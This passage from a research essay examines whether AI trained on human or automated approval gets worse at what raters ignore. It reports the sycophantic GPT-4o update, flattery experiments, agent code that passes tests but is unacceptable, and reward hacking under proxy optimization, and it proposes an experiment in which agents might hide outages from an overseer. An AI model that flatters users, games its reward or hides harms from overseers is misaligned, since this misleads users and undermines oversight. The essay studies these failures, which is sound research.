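Researchers could measure how well people make such estimates. They would collect pairs of engineering plans that looked equally good at the time, where one plan later had a serious consequence missing from its original assessment. Trained forecasters who didn't know the results would say which plan was more likely to produce a surprise. If they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the researchers would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of all plans produced surprises, as in the invented archive, finding 200 surprises would take about 10,000 plans.

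The overseer should also compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as counting the materials in each plan that have been in use for less than ten years. If the rule does just as well, the overseer doesn't need the forecasters.

In a test with old plans, forecasters may recognize famous failures or know about dangers discovered later. New plans avoid this problem, but the researchers then have to wait for the surprises, perhaps as long as it took to discover the solvent in the New England pipes.

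Success with ordinary plans would justify a discount, but it wouldn't show that an agent can safely maximize approval after the discount. To test that, the researchers would have to let an agent search for the plans that score highest on discounted approval, then check whether the forecasters' estimates still predict surprises among those plans. If they do, an overseer can allow for much of what it hasn't thought of, and outside limits such as caps or quantilizers become less important. Otherwise, the discount has mainly led the agent to find harmful plans that look safe, and safety will depend mostly on those limits.

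A simulated water network would make this last test much faster, because the researchers could run ten years in an afternoon. They could build in a harmful reaction and keep it secret from the forecasters, but every surprise in the simulation would be one that a researcher had thought of.

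## Whether systems trained on approval get worse on what raters do not consider

Lindner doesn't expect overseers' errors to be biased toward the steps that set up a hack, while Ngo and Filan describe cases in which raters systematically favor something harmful. Who is right depends on how the value that overseers model correlates with the value they don't in real systems. The evidence is uneven, and much of it concerns automated scores instead of approval.

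### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Someone who clicks right after reading an answer hasn't yet seen its results, so the click is close to approval. (A user who runs the suggested code before clicking is giving outcome feedback.) The clicks didn't reflect most of the answers' later effects. In its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

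None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. So the evidence that the model got worse is OpenAI's own judgment after the release, with no before-and-after figures.

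OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. It had combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial separately. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in the reward's weights can make training encourage agreeable answers. In a made-up example, an agreeable answer scores 1 point higher on clicks and 0.5 lower on the primary signal. If clicks have a weight of 30% and the primary signal 70%, agreeableness changes the total reward by 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so training discourages it. If the weights are 40% and 60%, the change is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and training encourages it.

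The case fits two explanations equally well. Users may have correctly judged the answers to be pleasant but ignored the later harms, which would be omission. Or the flattery may have made them overrate things they did consider, such as whether the advice was sound. Either way, the reward comes right after the answer, so myopic training would have reinforced the same behavior.

In its first account, OpenAI also said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would capture some of the omitted costs, but long-term satisfaction is outcome feedback, and rewarding it could train a chatbot to build a user's attachment over many conversations.

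### Flattering assistants that people rate highly

Controlled experiments show more precisely what users' ratings can miss. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how flattering assistants affect the way people handle personal disputes. An expanded version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

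Taken together, 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Everyone then rated the quality of the reply, how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery on these ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

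| Experiment | Rated quality | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants who had received flattery were also less likely to apologize or admit fault in their letters to the other person. Half of them did, compared with 75% of the others.

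The raters judged the quality of the reply. Their ratings didn't reflect what it did to the other person in the dispute, whom the flattering replies mentioned less often. So between these two kinds of reply, the rated part and the omitted part move in opposite directions. If one point of willingness to repair were worth as much as one point of quality, the slopes would be about −2.1, −1.2 and −1.1, all past the threshold at which selection does net harm. But nobody has shown that the two are worth the same, and comparing two extreme kinds of reply is weak evidence about the ordinary ones in between.

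Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The differences they found are therefore between praise and condemnation, and the condemnation may have made some participants more apologetic than they needed to be. This matters most in the live chats, where the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, because a participant who did nothing wrong harms no one by not apologizing.

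The researchers also didn't train a model on the ratings, so they didn't test whether more selection makes the harm worse. Liang and colleagues did train chatbots on immediate ratings, and customers were worse off, but largely because the chatbots made false claims about products.

These experiments concern people's approval, but the researchers varied flattery, so flattery of the rater could explain the whole result. Participants often described the flattering model as objective or fair. Another possible explanation is that raters don't consider the other person in the dispute. To separate the two, researchers could have people with no stake in the dispute rate the same replies. If these outsiders also preferred the flattering replies and gave no thought to the other person, the second explanation would be the right one.

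### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Flattery can't affect an automated test, so omission is easier to isolate in code. But a test runs the program and checks its output, so it scores results rather than approval.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that 38% of the agent's attempts passed tests written by human developers, which the agent couldn't see. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Even those that passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work.

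The reviewers also recorded faults that the tests weren't designed to detect.

| Fault | Share of 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

These faults are about equally common across the columns, which suggests a correlation near zero. If the agent had passed the tests by neglecting everything else, they would be clearly more common in the right-hand column. However, that column has only four submissions, so one more or one fewer with a given fault changes that fault's rate by 25 percentage points.

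METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reported a larger comparison. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to a program) for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test-based benchmark, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

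After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

Test scores also rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release. Even a firm result wouldn't show that the omitted qualities got worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30 even though the average passing patch is as good as before.

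Acceptance rose along with test scores, so better scores didn't generally mean less acceptable code. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. But developers train models on much more than tests, so comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for test scores. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer. METR warns that models newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet might give different results.

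OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but found one exception in a small check of 27 problems.

### Reward models optimized too far

None of these comparisons increased optimization pressure while keeping everything else fixed. Research on reward models has done so since 2022, when Gao and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized language models to score well on these proxies.

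The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain from choosing the best of $n$ answers followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. For best-of-$n$ selection the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. So if the gain peaked at the best of 19 answers, it would be back to zero at the best of about 8,000. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$.

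Past the peak, the part of the gold score that the proxy missed fell faster than the proxy's score rose, which is the pattern critics of training on approval worry about. But the proxies missed only what a small model fails to learn from a larger one. If the large model left out some consequence, its gold score didn't reflect it either, and the curve wouldn't show any damage. The large model had learned from human ratings, so if those raters favored flattery, it could have counted flattery as true quality.

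*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how such a peak can arise without any random error. Three possible outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. The model initially produces them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, and at these frequencies the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.93. Training then multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$ and rescales, where a smaller $\lambda$ means more pressure.

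| Pressure | Share of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 4% | 0.88 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 48% | 0.66 |
| $\lambda$ close to 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

A developer who measured the correlation before training, or stopped to check at $\lambda = 0.02$, would have found nothing wrong.

Later work has found similar curves with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that answer quality rises and then falls in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

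Systems trained on approval do not always get worse on what raters do not consider. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It also cites a case in which stronger selection merely failed to improve what the score left out. Revising a prompt raised an automated score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model copied the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

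In *Better Call Reward* (2026), by contrast, the part that the reward omitted clearly got worse. The researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on an automated proxy. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a separate set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. No human rated the answers during training, although such answers might well impress a human rater.

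The newest scaling law concerns the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Data therefore buys safety slowly. With a thousand times as many comparisons, a developer should raise the KL limit by only about 7.

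Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak scores with an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 for error-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They leave tests with human preferences, and with actual training of the language model, to future work.

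More comparisons make a proxy match its raters more closely. But if the raters never think about corrosion, 300,000 of their judgments contain no more information about it than 600 do.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes a fixed approval model with a known omission, raises optimization pressure, and measures the omitted harm under both myopic training and ordinary RL. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) predicts in which direction, and how far, a specific edit to a reward model will move each behavior of the trained system. This is closely related because deleting one consequence from an overseer's ratings is an edit of this kind.

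A simulated water network would be a suitable setting. Each month the agent chooses some maintenance work and gets a reward for low labor costs and few recorded outages. The overseer is a fixed program that adds a forecast of both for the coming year and ignores everything else. The agent can't flatter or persuade the program, and the program has no unstated preference for thorough work, which the rater in the test-driven development experiment apparently had. The simulator records the damage the overseer ignores, and neither the agent nor the overseer can see that record.

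The researchers would train some agents with myopic optimization and others with ordinary RL, using the same rewards and the same approval. They would then repeat both kinds of training with an overseer that counts the damage. Any damage in this second set would come from something other than the overseer's failure to count it, such as an agent that hasn't learned the task.

They should build in several kinds of damage, because the arguments for and against approval make different predictions about each.

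| Omitted damage comes from | Myopic training | Ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a coating, which saves labor at once | Rises with pressure | Rises with pressure |
| Moving the pressure sensors, if the overseer doesn't foresee the payoff | Stays flat | Rises with pressure |
| Moving the sensors, if the overseer foresees only the payoff | Rises with pressure | Rises with pressure |
| A labor-saving sealant that causes recorded outages within the episode | Rises with pressure | Falls, unless the agent learns to hide the outages |
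| Something unrelated to labor or outages | Stays flat | Stays flat |

The second row is the defenders' main claim, and the third is Filan's objection to it. In the fourth row, myopic training would do worse than ordinary RL because it removes outcome feedback.

To vary the pressure, the researchers could save each agent at many points during training and plot omitted damage against approval. Approval is a better scale than KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that RL reaches a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar amount of optimization, so equal KL doesn't mean equal pressure across methods. Before training, the researchers would estimate the correlation between approval and damage from ordinary maintenance plans and use it to predict the plot's slope. If the prediction held at low approval and failed at high approval, overseers couldn't rely on correlations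 from everyday plans.

The experiment would need many training runs. With ten per method, as in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference in average damage of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 runs per method, which is practical in a small simulation but expensive with large language models.

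In a second round, people could replace the program, with the same instruction to count only labor and outages. Any change in the damage would then come from people's own tendencies, such as a preference for careful work or a weakness for flattery.

A simulation can't show which correlations are common in practice, because the researchers choose them. To find out, they could use real code and skip the training. An agent would write 100 patches for each of METR's 95 problems, and a reviewer would read each patch quickly and rate it only on whether it seems to fix the problem. For each problem, maintainers who haven't seen the ratings would then check a random patch, the best-rated of 10 and the best-rated of 100 for damage to other parts of the program. This would take 9,500 quick ratings but only 285 careful reviews, slightly fewer than the AI-written patches in METR's study.
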